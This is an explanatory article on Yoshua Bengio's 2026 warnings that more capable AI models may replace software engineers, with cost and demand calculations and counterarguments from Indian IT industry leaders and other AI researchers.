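# Yoshua Bengio's warning that frontier AI models will replace engineers

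## What Bengio said in New Delhi and on the podcast

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind almost all current artificial intelligence. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he warned that the most capable AI models may replace the engineers they now assist, and pointed to a recent fall in the share prices of Indian IT companies. Two months earlier, in *Creator of AI* (2025), an episode of the British interview podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he made the wider claim that AI will eventually be able to do most of the work people do at a keyboard.

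Whether Bengio is right matters particularly to India because about six million Indians work in IT. The industry has revenue of about $283 billion a year, much of it from supplying engineers to foreign companies. His claims take some care to establish because the podcast's producers, its host and several journalists attributed dates and phrases to him that were not his.

### Bengio and the summit

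Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, has worked on AI for about four decades. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. When Hinton and LeCun moved to industry in the early 2010s, he stayed at his university, partly because he disliked the prospect of AI-driven personalised advertising, as he told the podcaster Marina Mogilko in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed.

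His public role changed in 2023, when he moved his research to the dangers of AI. ChatGPT had convinced him that machines could handle language about as well as people, years before most researchers had expected. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI systems that are safe by design. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of experts reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI for governments. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*, he signed a one-sentence statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction. Jobs are a side subject for him. He is about as well placed as anyone alive to judge what the models can do, but his remarks about hiring deserve roughly the weight of an informed outsider's opinion.

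The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an agenda that widened steadily, from the existential risks of frontier systems at Bletchley to AI's practical effects in New Delhi, the first host city in the Global South. The organisers had scheduled the summit for 16 to 20 February, but Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026) reports that it ran for six days and recorded more than 500,000 footfalls. That figure counts entries, so it overstates the number of people.

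*India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Krishnan, 2026) reported tens of thousands of delegates from over a hundred countries, with the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the guest list. At least 20 heads of state and government also came, though some attendees told NBC News that they saw fewer senior policymakers than at earlier summits (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, 2026). According to *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026), the crowds jammed the roads so badly one evening that Bengio had to address a Canadian Embassy event on his safety report by video.

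### The terms, and how an Indian IT firm earns its money

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. A model usually loses the label within about a year. The most important example here is Claude, from the American company Anthropic. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. If a customer reports a bug, an AI assistant suggests a line of code to the engineer who is looking for the fault, while an agent searches the program, writes the correction, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail.

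*Substitution* means that AI does work that a person would otherwise have been hired to do. It can happen without anyone losing a job, since a vacancy that a company never advertises also counts. *Augmentation* means that AI makes a worker more productive while the worker remains necessary. The two can occur together, which causes confusion. If an AI tool makes each engineer on a team of ten 25 per cent more productive, all ten are augmented, but eight can now do the work of ten. If the amount of work stays the same, the company has two more engineers than it needs.

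An *IT services firm*, such as TCS or Infosys, builds and runs software for other companies, largely by supplying engineers. A New York bank might hire such a firm to maintain its payment system, and the firm would assign a team based mostly in India, where salaries are lower. Under one common kind of contract, the client pays for engineers' time. The firm's revenue is then the number of engineers multiplied by the hours each can work, the share of those hours that clients pay for, and the hourly rate. In a made-up example, an engineer with 1,800 working hours a year, 80 per cent of them billed at $30 an hour, brings in $43,200. If salary and overheads come to $30,000, the firm keeps $13,200.

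A firm with this model grows mainly by hiring. It recruits new graduates for their first job, called *freshers* in India, trains them, and gives them simpler work, such as testing, under a smaller number of experienced engineers.

Capable agents could hurt such a business. If agents take over a fifth of the hours on a contract that bills by time, revenue from the contract falls by a fifth, unless the firm raises its rates or finds its engineers other work. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm gains at first because it delivers the same software with fewer people, but the client will probably ask for a lower price at renewal. The firms respond that somebody must also fit AI into the systems of large companies. Industry leaders made that case at a conference in Mumbai the same month, where a reporter for The Core (2026) found them willing to admit the challenge and confident that clients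 would keep paying them for this work.

Some engineers in India work outside this arrangement, in *global capability centres*, which are offices that foreign companies own and staff to do their own technical work. The employer pays these engineers but bills no one for their hours, so it keeps the whole saving if an AI system does some of the work.

### The remarks in New Delhi

Bengio's comments on engineers circulated in machine-written news summaries dated 18 February, the third day of the summit. The summaries paraphrase most of what he said, and the exact setting is uncertain, so the wording is less reliable than in his recorded interviews, though the substance is clear enough. He said that AI models now mostly help engineers but may do the engineering themselves as they grow more capable. An employer will then ask, in the phrase the summaries attribute to him, "why would you hire someone?"

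That question is about hiring, and so about substitution in the sense above, which doesn't require mass dismissals. For an Indian IT services firm, hiring fewer people and dismissing staff are more alike than they sound, because a firm that grows by recruiting thousands of graduates can shrink just by recruiting fewer.

Bengio cited the drop in Indian IT shares earlier that month as evidence that the process had begun to worry investors. Business Today (2026) reported that the sell-off followed the release of an updated version of Claude with a plug-in for legal services.

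Bengio also warned India against depending on other countries' models. He criticised the government's preference for *small models*, which can be trained and run on modest hardware and usually serve a narrow purpose, as set out in the AI chapter of the Government of India's *Economic Survey 2025-26*. The survey calls for India to deploy AI in ways that are "economically grounded and socially responsive". A month earlier, in an interview at Davos for Business Today's *Who Will Control AI Power* (2026), Bengio had already urged India to go beyond using global AI tools and to build foundation models with like-minded countries. He has also compared reliance on foreign AI to reliance on foreign oil, according to Lakshkar's *India Pursues AI Sovereignty Amid Expert Warnings on Dependency*.

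Bengio sounded more cautious about the technology when he presented the International AI Safety Report at the summit on Friday 20 February. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that he described AI as "jagged", meaning extremely good at many complex tasks and really bad at many simple ones. For that reason, he called the idea of a single moment at which AI reaches human level "meaningless", and he added that businesses need to work out whether AI is good for what they are trying to do. He also complained that governments were doing too little about job losses. The report forecasts that general-purpose AI will automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. The early evidence it reviews shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers.

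These statements are compatible with the warning about engineers, but they limit it. A jagged model can write code brilliantly and still fail at some small part of the job that an engineer handles without thinking, and as long as it does, the employer has a reason to hire someone. Bengio's warning was about models better than those of February 2026, while his report's findings on employment were about the effects of models that companies had already deployed.

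Executives at the same summit were less worried, at least in public. That Friday the heads of TCS, Infosys and HCLTech sat on a panel about AI and the IT services business, recorded in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). Another panellist, Arundhati Bhattacharya of the software company Salesforce, argued that headlines about agents replacing business software were overstated, because a product that works in a large company also needs controls on what the software may do and an understanding of how the company operates.

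Bengio made his mildest statement of those weeks in the interview with Mogilko, which was recorded in January and released on 16 February, the day the summit opened. When she asked whether software engineering would still exist in five to ten years, he replied, "We might need less engineers." He found it ironic that the people who build AI might be among the first to lose their jobs to it. But he was "not that worried about those people", because demand for computer scientists was still growing very fast and their salaries were very large. He worried more about workers in service jobs that need little expertise, which he thought current AI could already replace with a bit of engineering.

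How far this softens the New Delhi warning depends on whom Bengio meant by "those people". Mogilko had asked about software engineers in general, but Bengio's answer started from the people who build AI systems, a small and very well-paid group. A 22-year-old who tests banking software in Pune is nominally a computer scientist but has few of the advantages that Bengio gave as his reasons for not worrying. Reading the January interview as a promise that Indian engineers are safe would be as misleading as quoting the New Delhi remark without his more reassuring comments.

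### The podcast

Steven Bartlett, the host of The Diary of a CEO, released his conversation with Bengio on 18 December 2025. It lasts an hour and forty minutes, and most of it is about other dangers, such as agents with goals that people cannot control, autonomous weapons and cybercrime. The passage on jobs runs from about the 37th minute to the 41st.

Bengio's claim there has several parts, but the press mostly reported only the conclusion. He said AI systems will be able to do more and more of the work that people do "unless we hit a wall scientifically", meaning some obstacle that stops AI from getting smarter. Royle (2025) quoted this condition in full in *The scientist that helped create AI*. Bengio expected AI to reach "cognitive jobs" first, the ones "you can do behind a keyboard". Even when the technology works, he said, "it takes years for companies to really integrate that into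 their workflows", although they are eager to do it. He concluded that it was a matter of time.

In this argument, a model becomes able to do a job before employers reorganise their work around it. A forecast of when models will gain that ability is therefore little guide to how many engineers will be employed in a given year.

Hinton often advises people to become plumbers. Bengio agreed that physical jobs like plumbing would take longer to automate, but thought the protection was "only a temporary thing". As companies deploy more robots, they collect more data from them, which should help the robots improve. When Bartlett asked whether AI could wipe out all work, Bengio said, "So eventually, it's going to happen."

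### What others added

The episode's title includes the words "These Jobs Won't Exist in 24 Months!", which is marketing by the podcast's producers. It also fits badly with Bengio's view, which he had just stated, that companies need years to integrate the technology. According to a summary of the episode, Bengio said that jobs will go "in the next year or two", but given the time companies need, that forecast could at most describe the first few jobs to go. The following month, he told Mogilko that he was "fairly agnostic about timelines".

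The headline of Royle's Fortune article refers to "every single job". This is a fair, if sensational, summary of Bengio's view of the very long run, since he expects robots to catch up eventually. Royle also reported that Bengio had admitted everyone's jobs would be affected within five years, but it was Bartlett who raised the five-year figure in the conversation, citing Bengio's earlier interview with the Financial Times.

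IBTimes UK's *AI Creator Outlines Why Jobs Survive For Now* contains a smaller error. It quotes Bengio as saying that AI will in time do "most of the jobs that people do these days", but those words were Bartlett's, and Bengio specified the cognitive jobs. The error matters little because Bengio himself told Mogilko that if AI keeps developing as it has, machines will be able to handle most of what people do in their jobs.

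Bengio's own five-year forecast is narrower than the one in Fortune. BetaKit reported that he said at an earlier conference, World Summit AI, that AI would be "at human level for programming tasks" in five years. He gave Mogilko about the same figure and said he had reached it by extending a curve from the research group METR, which measures how long a software task can be, in hours of human work, before AI fails at it. He added that progress could slow down or speed up. The forecast is about what the models will be able to do, and companies will need additional years to build them into their work.

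## The case that better models will replace engineers

Bengio has never set out his view as a formal argument, but the podcast, the interview with Mogilko and the remarks in New Delhi supply the parts. It rests on four premises:

1. AI models will keep becoming more capable. Bengio argues for this, on condition that research does not hit a wall.
2. At some level of capability, a model does an engineer's whole task and no longer just part of it. Bengio mostly assumes this.
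3. Employers want to use such a model. Bengio says so and gives brief reasons.
4. Companies need years to build it into their work. Bengio states this as a plain fact.

He concludes that employers will hire fewer engineers after a delay. This assumes that demand for software will not grow fast enough to make up for the engineering time saved on each program. If cheaper software leads customers to order much more of it, a company could still need as many engineers as before. Bengio doesn't defend this assumption, and his remark in January about the fast-growing demand for computer scientists counts somewhat against it.

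### Why capability should keep rising

Bengio's main evidence is the METR curve. He told Mogilko, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that the length of the software tasks AI can do doubles every seven months and stood at about half an hour in January 2026. At that rate, it would double between eight and nine times in five years, growing about 380-fold to 190 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. "Human level" in his forecast therefore means roughly that a manager can give a model a month's work and get it back finished.

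The date depends heavily on the doubling time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, they reach 190 hours in under three years. If it doubles every year, they take between eight and nine years. METR publishes curves for different success rates, and models manage much longer tasks at a 50 per cent chance of success than at 80 per cent. Bengio did not say which curve he had in mind.

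Bengio also expects progress because AI may speed up its own development. In January he thought AI was accelerating AI research but not driving it. He said that if AI came to match the best AI researchers and engineers, all its other skills could improve faster too.

Hinton holds nearly the same view. In a CNN interview reported by Fortune (2025), he also gave a doubling time of about seven months, and predicted that in a few years AI would do software projects that now take a month of labour. His agreement adds less support because both men appear to be extrapolating from the same trend.

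### From part of a task to all of it

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a more capable model will be able to do the whole task, and Bengio's own views give reason to doubt it. If AI stays "jagged", as he put it at the summit, a model could pass the month-long mark on METR's tasks and still be very bad at finding out what a client's finance department wants.

This objection doesn't rule out a weaker version of the argument. Suppose that ten engineers each spend 80 per cent of their time on tasks that a model can do from start to finish. The remaining work would amount to two full-time jobs, plus checking the model's output. The employer would still need engineers, but far fewer than ten.

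That calculation works only if the tasks can be cleanly separated, and they may not be. An engineer often knows what the client wants because she wrote the last version of the program. If a model writes the next one, she will gradually lose the knowledge that made her useful for the remaining 20 per cent.

### What an accepted task costs

"Why would you hire someone?" sounds like a rhetorical question, but an employer can answer it with a cost comparison. For the AI, the relevant figure is the average cost of getting one piece of work that the employer can accept:

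cost per accepted task = (price of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Dividing by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. If a model succeeds once in four attempts, the employer pays on average for four attempts and four checks to get one usable result.

In an illustrative example, an offshore engineer takes eight hours to do a task at $25 an hour, for a total of $200. One attempt by AI costs $50, including the checking. If 20 per cent of attempts succeed, each accepted task costs $250, which is more than the engineer. At 50 per cent, it costs $100. The break-even rate is 25 per cent ($50 divided by $200), and above that the AI is cheaper. No employer would keep an engineer who failed at nearly three tasks in four, but a model that fails that often can still be worth using because each attempt costs much less than the engineer's work.

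Low wages raise the bar, since the same $50 is a larger share of a smaller cost. How far they raise it depends on who does the checking. Suppose that the $50 consists of $10 for the model and 1.6 hours of an engineer's time at $25 an hour. If the checker's pay varies along with that of the engineer whom the AI might replace, the threshold moves much less:

| Engineer's cost per hour | Cost of the eight-hour task | Threshold if an attempt always costs $50 | Threshold if the checker costs the same per hour as the engineer |
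|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $80 | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| $25 | $200 | 25% | 25% |
| $100 | $800 | 6.3% | 21.3% |

Indian engineers' low wages thus protect them well against a model that is expensive to run, but little against a cheap one whose work other Indian engineers check. Their wages protect them most when the checker is expensive. If the client's engineer in New York reviews the AI's work at $100 an hour, each attempt costs $170, and the AI has to succeed 85 per cent of the time to beat the $25-an-hour engineer on cost.

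The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often untrue. A model that fails because it lacks information about an undocumented rule in a bank's payment system will fail again on a retry. In an extreme case, the model always succeeds at 40 per cent of tasks and never at the others. A sensible employer would then try the model once on each task and give the failures to an engineer. The average task would cost $50 plus 60 per cent of $200, or $170, compared with $125 under the formula. The saving is smaller, but the threshold is still 25 per cent.

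The same example gives a rough estimate of the effect on hiring. Averaged over all tasks, engineers spend 1.6 hours checking the model's attempt and 4.8 hours doing the tasks it failed. That makes 6.4 hours per task instead of eight, so the employer needs a fifth fewer engineers for the same work. At the 25 per cent threshold the reduction is only 5 per cent, and at a success rate of 90 per cent it is 70 per cent. Employers will therefore have a reason to use AI while they still need most of their engineers. Actual success rates vary a great deal with the kind of task, so one company may need far fewer engineers for some work and almost as many as before for other work.

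The formula also holds only if checking catches every failure. Suppose instead that the model succeeds half the time, the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $2,000 to fix later. The average cost of an accepted task then rises from $100 to about $273, which makes the engineer cheaper again at $200, although a fair comparison would add the cost of the engineer's own mistakes. In software where undetected errors are very expensive, such as a payment system, the quality of the checking can matter more than the price of the model.

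Finally, the formula leaves out the cost of reorganising the work, which helps explain the delay Bengio expects. An employer that saves $30 a task on 10,000 tasks a year saves $300,000 a year. If new procedures, security reviews and training cost $900,000, the employer will need three years to recover the money, and it might reasonably put off the change until models improve.

### Why employers would want it, and who is most exposed

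Bengio told Mogilko that many companies were already trying to replace service workers with current AI. On another occasion he warned businesses against judging AI by the usual return on investment, because a company that holds back may become uncompetitive and lose everything. If he is right about that, even employers who want to keep their engineers will have to follow competitors that replace theirs.

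Vineet Nayar, a former chief executive of HCL Technologies, was blunter about Indian firms on the opening day of the New Delhi summit. According to The Free Press Journal's *Indian IT Firms To Remain Focused On Profits Rather Than Jobs* (2026), he said that profit would drive Indian companies, including IT companies, and that anyone who expected them to create employment "must be dreaming". Nayar ran one of these companies, so his opinion of their motives carries some weight. But it supports only part of Bengio's argument, because Nayar expected start-ups to create new jobs on a mass scale, and an engineer whom TCS doesn't hire may find work at one.

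Whether a company profits from replacing engineers with AI depends partly on how it charges customers. The hypothetical engineer in the earlier example brings in $43,200 a year and costs $30,000. A company that sells a software product would save $30,000 by replacing such an engineer, and its revenue would stay the same because customers pay for the product however it was made. An IT services firm that bills by time would also save $30,000 but lose the $43,200, leaving it $13,200 worse off before paying for the AI.

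The services firm might therefore prefer not to change, but its client also influences the decision. If the firm bills the $25 engineer at $30 an hour, the eight-hour task costs the client $240, and the client's threshold is about 21 per cent. The client has reason to switch before the firm does, and a rival firm can offer to do the work with AI for less. A firm that sells engineers' time is therefore more exposed than one that sells a product.

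Product companies have a different problem because their customers may build the software themselves. Clara Shih, a former AI executive at Salesforce and Meta, told the American programme 60 Minutes that one to three people working with AI agents can now build software that once needed dozens. Newsroom America's *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026) reports that she expected job losses to begin with entry-level workers. Her account is an impression unsupported by measurement, but if it is even roughly right, it is bad news for firms that grow by recruiting freshers.

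Bengio allows an exception for jobs in which people will want to deal with a human even when a machine is just as capable. He gave Mogilko the examples of nurses, nannies and psychotherapists, and thought that managers, who are "on the human side of things", might also keep their jobs. He was more hopeful than certain about this. The exception would do little to protect most engineers, since a bank that needs its payment system tested doesn't particularly want a human tester. It might protect the senior people who meet clients and decide what the software should do.

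### Allies with shorter deadlines

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known forecasts about software engineering. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, he predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. At Davos in January 2026 he said models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of software engineers' work from start to finish.

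The first forecast could come true without any job losses, because AI could write every line of code while engineers stay fully employed deciding what it should write. Only the Davos forecast matches Bengio's premise about whole tasks. The period it covers ends in January 2027, about four years before the date Bengio gets from the METR curve.

Amodei sounded closer to Bengio at the summit. Infinity Compliance's *Dario Amodei bets big on India* (2026) reports his claim that AI was "increasingly close to a country of geniuses in the data centre". But in a discussion covered by Voice&Data, he contrasted exponential gains in software engineering and biomedicine with slower economic benefits. NE Herald's *Anthropic CEO urges India to embrace AI governance* reports that he also warned India of "big economic turmoil". The article describes a partnership between Anthropic and Infosys to build agents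 for telecoms companies, and later for banks and manufacturers. Amodei sells these models, which gives him a reason to talk up their abilities. The partnership suggests that, for now, Anthropic finds an IT services firm useful for getting its models into large companies.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, went further in a Financial Times interview quoted by The Free Press Journal. He expected AI to fully automate most tasks in white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, which means between about February and August 2027. His examples were lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers. His forecast leaves almost no time for integration, which Bengio thinks will take years.

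Hinton, who has no product to sell, is less definite. He said in August 2026 that the technology giants were "betting on AI replacing a lot of workers", but that nobody knew what would happen in ten years' time (Fore, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*). The bet is good evidence that the companies want to replace workers, but much weaker evidence that they will succeed.

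### What Bengio has said since the summit

Bengio has said less about engineers since February than the headlines suggest. Royle's article, which appeared on Fortune's site again on 26 March 2026, repeats the podcast remarks from December, though a reader could easily mistake it for a new warning.

On 13 July, Bengio took his main public step on jobs by signing *We Must Act Now*, a four-sentence statement that four economists had organised with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, and KSAT (2026) reports that some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did too. The statement warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could bring large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards. It asks leaders to steer AI towards complementing people more and replacing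 them less. Bengio also issued a separate statement in which, according to the Daily Herald, he argued from the trajectory of AI development, as he had in January.

The statement doesn't single out engineers or give a date for job losses. Business Today's *Rare global appeal by 200+ experts* (2026) presented it alongside the "increasingly aggressive forecasts" of AI industry leaders, and it looks restrained compared with Suleyman's.

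Since then Bengio has mostly returned to his main subject, the dangers of AI. In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons, as BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview published on 24 November, has a similar theme.

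Bengio's timing does not appear to have changed. His heavily hedged January estimate of about five years seems to be his latest dated forecast for programming, and the July statement's ten-year horizon is compatible with it. Five years from January 2026 is early 2031, and if companies then need a few more years to adapt, the largest effect on hiring would come in the 2030s. Freshers could be affected much sooner because their tasks are the simplest and a model is most likely to succeed at them, although their low pay raises the success rate it must reach to replace them.

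## The case that engineers will stay in demand

Many software company leaders and some well-known AI researchers expect engineers to remain in demand as the models improve. The most prominent of them in India is Nandan Nilekani, the chairman and co-founder of Infosys. At the Bloomberg New Economy Forum in New Delhi on 13 October 2026, he dismissed fears of job losses in Indian IT services as "hogwash". He was answering Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, who had called AI a "slow-moving tsunami". Rediff's *Nandan Nilekani* (2026) reports that he described such warnings as "disaster marketing to suit the interests of large capital" and said firms like Infosys were needed more than ever.

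Supporters of this view make three arguments, which they tend to treat as one. The first is that customers buy more software when it gets cheaper. The second is that people are still needed to deal with old computer systems and messy data, and to take responsibility for the work. The third is that large companies are slow to adopt new technology.

### The speakers and their stakes

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now runs the training company DeepLearning.AI, said in October that once AI has raised their engineers' output, companies "want to hire a lot more of them" (IANS, *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities*, 2026). He said that American job postings for engineers had risen, and he urged workers to learn new skills.

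Ng had gone further in May. In *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (2026), a letter in his company's newsletter, The Batch, he accused AI companies of exaggerating job losses so that they can charge more. Business software often costs $100 to $1,000 per user per year, he argued, but $10,000 looks reasonable for a product that can replace an employee on $100,000. This may be a fair criticism of some AI companies, but it doesn't apply to Bengio, who runs a non-profit and has no model to sell.

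Yann LeCun, Bengio's fellow Turing Award winner, spoke at the New Delhi summit on 19 February. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he predicted that AI would be "an amplifier for human intelligence" and that everyone would manage a staff of intelligent machines. He regards today's language models as mostly a better way to retrieve information, but he made a partial exception for writing code, the ability most relevant to engineers. His prediction also leaves open how many managers an employer will want, since a senior engineer who now leads ten people could lead ten agents instead.

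Sham Arora, the chief technology officer of the IT services firm Tech Mahindra, said in an interview with Outlook Business, *AI Is Certainly Changing the Work of the IT Industry* (2026), that the industry's work was certainly changing and would "perhaps" increase. He also advised investors to be bullish about the industry.

All four have a commercial interest in their positions. Nilekani and Arora need clients and shareholders to believe in their firms. Ng's company sells the reskilling he recommends, and the May newsletter advertises one of its courses. LeCun chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a start-up working on an alternative to language models, although he doubted those models long before he founded it. These interests don't make them wrong, and Amodei has the opposite incentive.

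Nilekani's own remarks are harder to reconcile. In August he told a policy forum in India that large companies would probably be "net job losers", because they reduce every job to a few tasks that are easy to automate. He expected small businesses to supply the new jobs, according to Rediff's *Nandan Nilekani* (2026). Infosys is itself a large company that divides projects into standard tasks and trains freshers to do them, though perhaps he meant that its clients would cut staff and pay Infosys to automate the work.

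### Cheaper software and the demand for it

Amit Chadha, the chief executive of L&T Technology Services, which designs products and software for manufacturers, told The Week that when AI shortens development, clients order more iterations and features. He expected to add about 1,000 people over the year, though he admitted to some pressure on prices for routine work. Arora gave an example of entirely new work. Tech Mahindra built a model for a large energy company that has taken in the manuals for all the equipment, and the company can now do preventive maintenance that it never did before.

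Whether the extra orders make up for the time saved depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that AI cuts the engineers' hours on each project to 60 per cent of what they were, and that the price falls in step. With a constant elasticity, customers then buy 0.6^(−elasticity) times as many projects. Multiplying by the hours per project gives:

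total hours = 0.6 × 0.6^(−elasticity) = 0.6^(1 − elasticity)

| Elasticity | Projects bought, compared with before | Total engineering hours, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129% | 77% |
| 1 | 167% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 215% | 129% |

Engineers gain only if the elasticity is above 1, which means that customers spend more on software in total after it becomes cheaper. Arora predicts that they will, but neither he nor Ng nor Chadha estimates the elasticity, and we could infer little about a bank's payment system from a figure for phone apps or office programs.

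The answer probably differs between kinds of work. A bank won't want a second payment system just because maintenance has become cheaper, but it may want many new programs. Nilekani told investors in February that many large companies spend 60 to 80 per cent of their IT budgets on maintenance (Infosys, 2026). If 70 per cent of engineers' hours go to maintenance with an elasticity of 0.5, and the rest to new software with an elasticity of 1.5, total hours fall to 93 per cent of their original level. These elasticities are guesses, but they show how the workforce could shrink even during a boom in new software.

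The calculation also assumes, generously, that the whole saving reaches the customer. If hours per unit of work fall to 60 per cent but the price falls only to 80 per cent, because the supplier keeps part of the saving or spends it on AI, then with an elasticity of 1.5 total hours fall to 84 per cent instead of growing. The elasticity would have to be about 2.3 to keep them level.

Bengio could accept all this and still expect engineers to lose out, because rising demand helps them only while some part of each project needs them. Suppose the elasticity is 1.5, which favours the engineers, and a fifth of the original price pays for things other than their time, such as computing. When AI has cut the hours per project to 60 per cent of the original, total hours are 107 per cent of their original level. Total hours are still 103 per cent when hours per project fall to 30 per cent, but they drop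 to 67 per cent when hours per project reach 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, total hours are only 11 per cent of the original level, even though customers are buying more than ten times as many projects. By then the price has nearly stopped falling, so demand no longer grows enough to make up for the lost hours.

On these assumptions, AI would first increase the number of engineers and then reduce it sharply. The strong hiring that Ng points to could therefore occur early on even if Bengio is right about the eventual outcome. Ng also expects many of the new jobs to be outside the large companies that have traditionally employed developers, which would be little help to a new graduate who was counting on a job at TCS or Infosys.

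### Old systems and accountability

Nilekani's best argument is about large companies' old computer systems. He told the investors that such a company may have mainframes from the 1960s and minicomputers from the 1980s that can't share data, with no documents explaining how they depend on one another. Some companies keep engineers in their seventies on contract, and call them in from Phoenix or Florida when something breaks, because nobody else understands the old programs.

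He thinks that most claims about AI's productivity are based on *greenfield* work, or new software written from scratch. Much of his industry's work is *brownfield*, which means changing an existing system without breaking anything that relies on it. A model that writes a good new program may still fail at this because it needs information that people know but haven't written down.

Infosys's work for the car-rental company Hertz gives some support to both sides. Hertz is replacing about three million lines of old code that run its reservations, fleet and prices. Balakrishna D.R., an Infosys executive, told investors that language models start to make things up when given that much code at once, so Infosys first has to shrink it and map how its parts connect. That work takes skilled people, but Claude then writes the new code and an OpenAI model criticises it, so AI already does some of the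 checking as well as the writing. Infosys's chief executive, Salil Parekh, told the same investors that modernising old systems had become much quicker and cheaper.

Nilekani argues that most of the work on a project would remain even if AI did all the coding. *AI Will Not Destroy Jobs, India Can Lead Global AI Adoption* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports his estimate that technology makes up about 30 per cent of a typical project, and governance, safeguards and business requirements make up the rest. He gave no source for the figure. If it's roughly right, it limits how much work AI can remove by writing code. But it also weakens the argument that cheaper software will keep engineers in demand, because free coding would lower the cost of such a project by at most 30 per cent and so bring in fewer extra orders than a larger fall in price.

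Most freshers also cannot do the remaining 70 per cent of the work. It includes persuading a client's departments to change how they operate, and a new graduate who has learned to test software is unlikely to be suited to that. Testing may not be safe from automation either. Anthropic's announcement of its partnership with Infosys lists testing among the things Claude will do, although Nilekani (2026), in *Chairman’s message* to Infosys's shareholders in May, put testing and validation first among the tasks that remain when coding becomes automatic.

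Accountability is a stronger reason to keep people. If a payment system fails, the bank wants a supplier that will answer for it, and a model can't sign a contract or pay damages. Infosys has used agents to generate more than two million lines of code for Danske Bank, and its engineers must validate that code. But the need for accountability protects the firm better than it protects most of its engineers, because Infosys is the one that answers to the bank, and it could employ a few experienced engineers to approve the work that a large team once did.

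### How slowly companies adopt AI

Nilekani uses the term "deployment gap" for the difference between what AI can do and what companies have managed to do with it. He told investors that a better model would change little, because companies still had to reorganise, retrain their staff and sort out their data. He compared this to self-driving cars, which almost two decades ago were expected within a year and now operate in a few American cities.

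Two days later Nilekani discussed the subject with Amodei at the summit, and they partly agreed. Amodei said that AI's economic impact could grow much larger even if the technology stopped improving that day, because companies take time to adopt it. Nilekani, drawing on his experience with Aadhaar, replied that getting a technology to a billion people also takes institutions, trust and negotiations with those who have an interest in the old system, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026).

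They disagreed about what would follow the delay. According to Voice&Data, Amodei suggested that AI could help India's economy grow by 20 to 25 per cent a year, and Nilekani replied that he would be happy with 10 per cent. LeCun, citing economists who study technological revolutions, said that AI might add only 0.6 per cent a year to productivity, or about 6 per cent over a decade. That figure is an average for a whole economy, so a small industry such as software could still change greatly.

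Amodei's point about frozen technology should worry engineers more than it reassures them. If companies are using only part of what today's models can do, some of the effect on jobs is still to come even if research hits the wall Bengio mentions. Infosys appears to be at that stage with its clients. Parekh (2026) reported in *Letter to the Shareholder* that there were AI-led programmes at 90 per cent of the company's 200 largest clients, but AI services brought in only 5.5 per cent of revenue in the last quarter of 2025.

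Deployment may also speed up with practice. Nilekani told Amodei about a digital system for farmers that took nine months to set up in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Ethiopia then set one up in three months, and adapting it for livestock took three weeks. He meant this as an encouraging story about spreading AI, but it also makes the deployment gap look less likely to last. Amodei added that use of Claude in India had doubled in four months. That is weaker evidence, because a developer can start using Claude in an afternoon, while reorganising a bank takes much longer.

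A slow change protects a firm's current engineers much better than it protects applicants. For example, a firm with 1,000 engineers might have 130 leave each year. If AI reduces the number it needs by 50 a year, the firm can avoid dismissals by hiring 80 people instead of 130, which leaves applicants with 38 per cent fewer openings.

Nilekani seems more worried about the social effects than his word "hogwash" suggests. He warned at the summit that white-collar resentment could do to AI what blue-collar resentment had done to globalisation. He proposed spreading useful applications faster, which would also shorten the delay.

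### How the services firms plan to profit

Infosys intends to earn money by closing the deployment gap for its clients. On 17 February, the day of its investor event, it announced a partnership with Anthropic. According to Anthropic (2026), the two companies will combine Claude and its coding agent, Claude Code, with Topaz, Infosys's set of AI tools and services. They plan to build agents for particular industries and help clients replace old systems. Amodei said a model could do well in a demonstration and still be far from ready for a regulated industry, and that Infosys had the expertise to close that gap.

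The partnership with Anthropic gives large companies a reason to keep paying Infosys. But TCS announced its own partnership with Anthropic in June, and Infosys also uses models from other companies, including OpenAI and Google. Infosys executive Satish H.C. told investors that AI capability was a commodity because everyone could buy it. On that view, Infosys's advantage has to come from knowing its clients.

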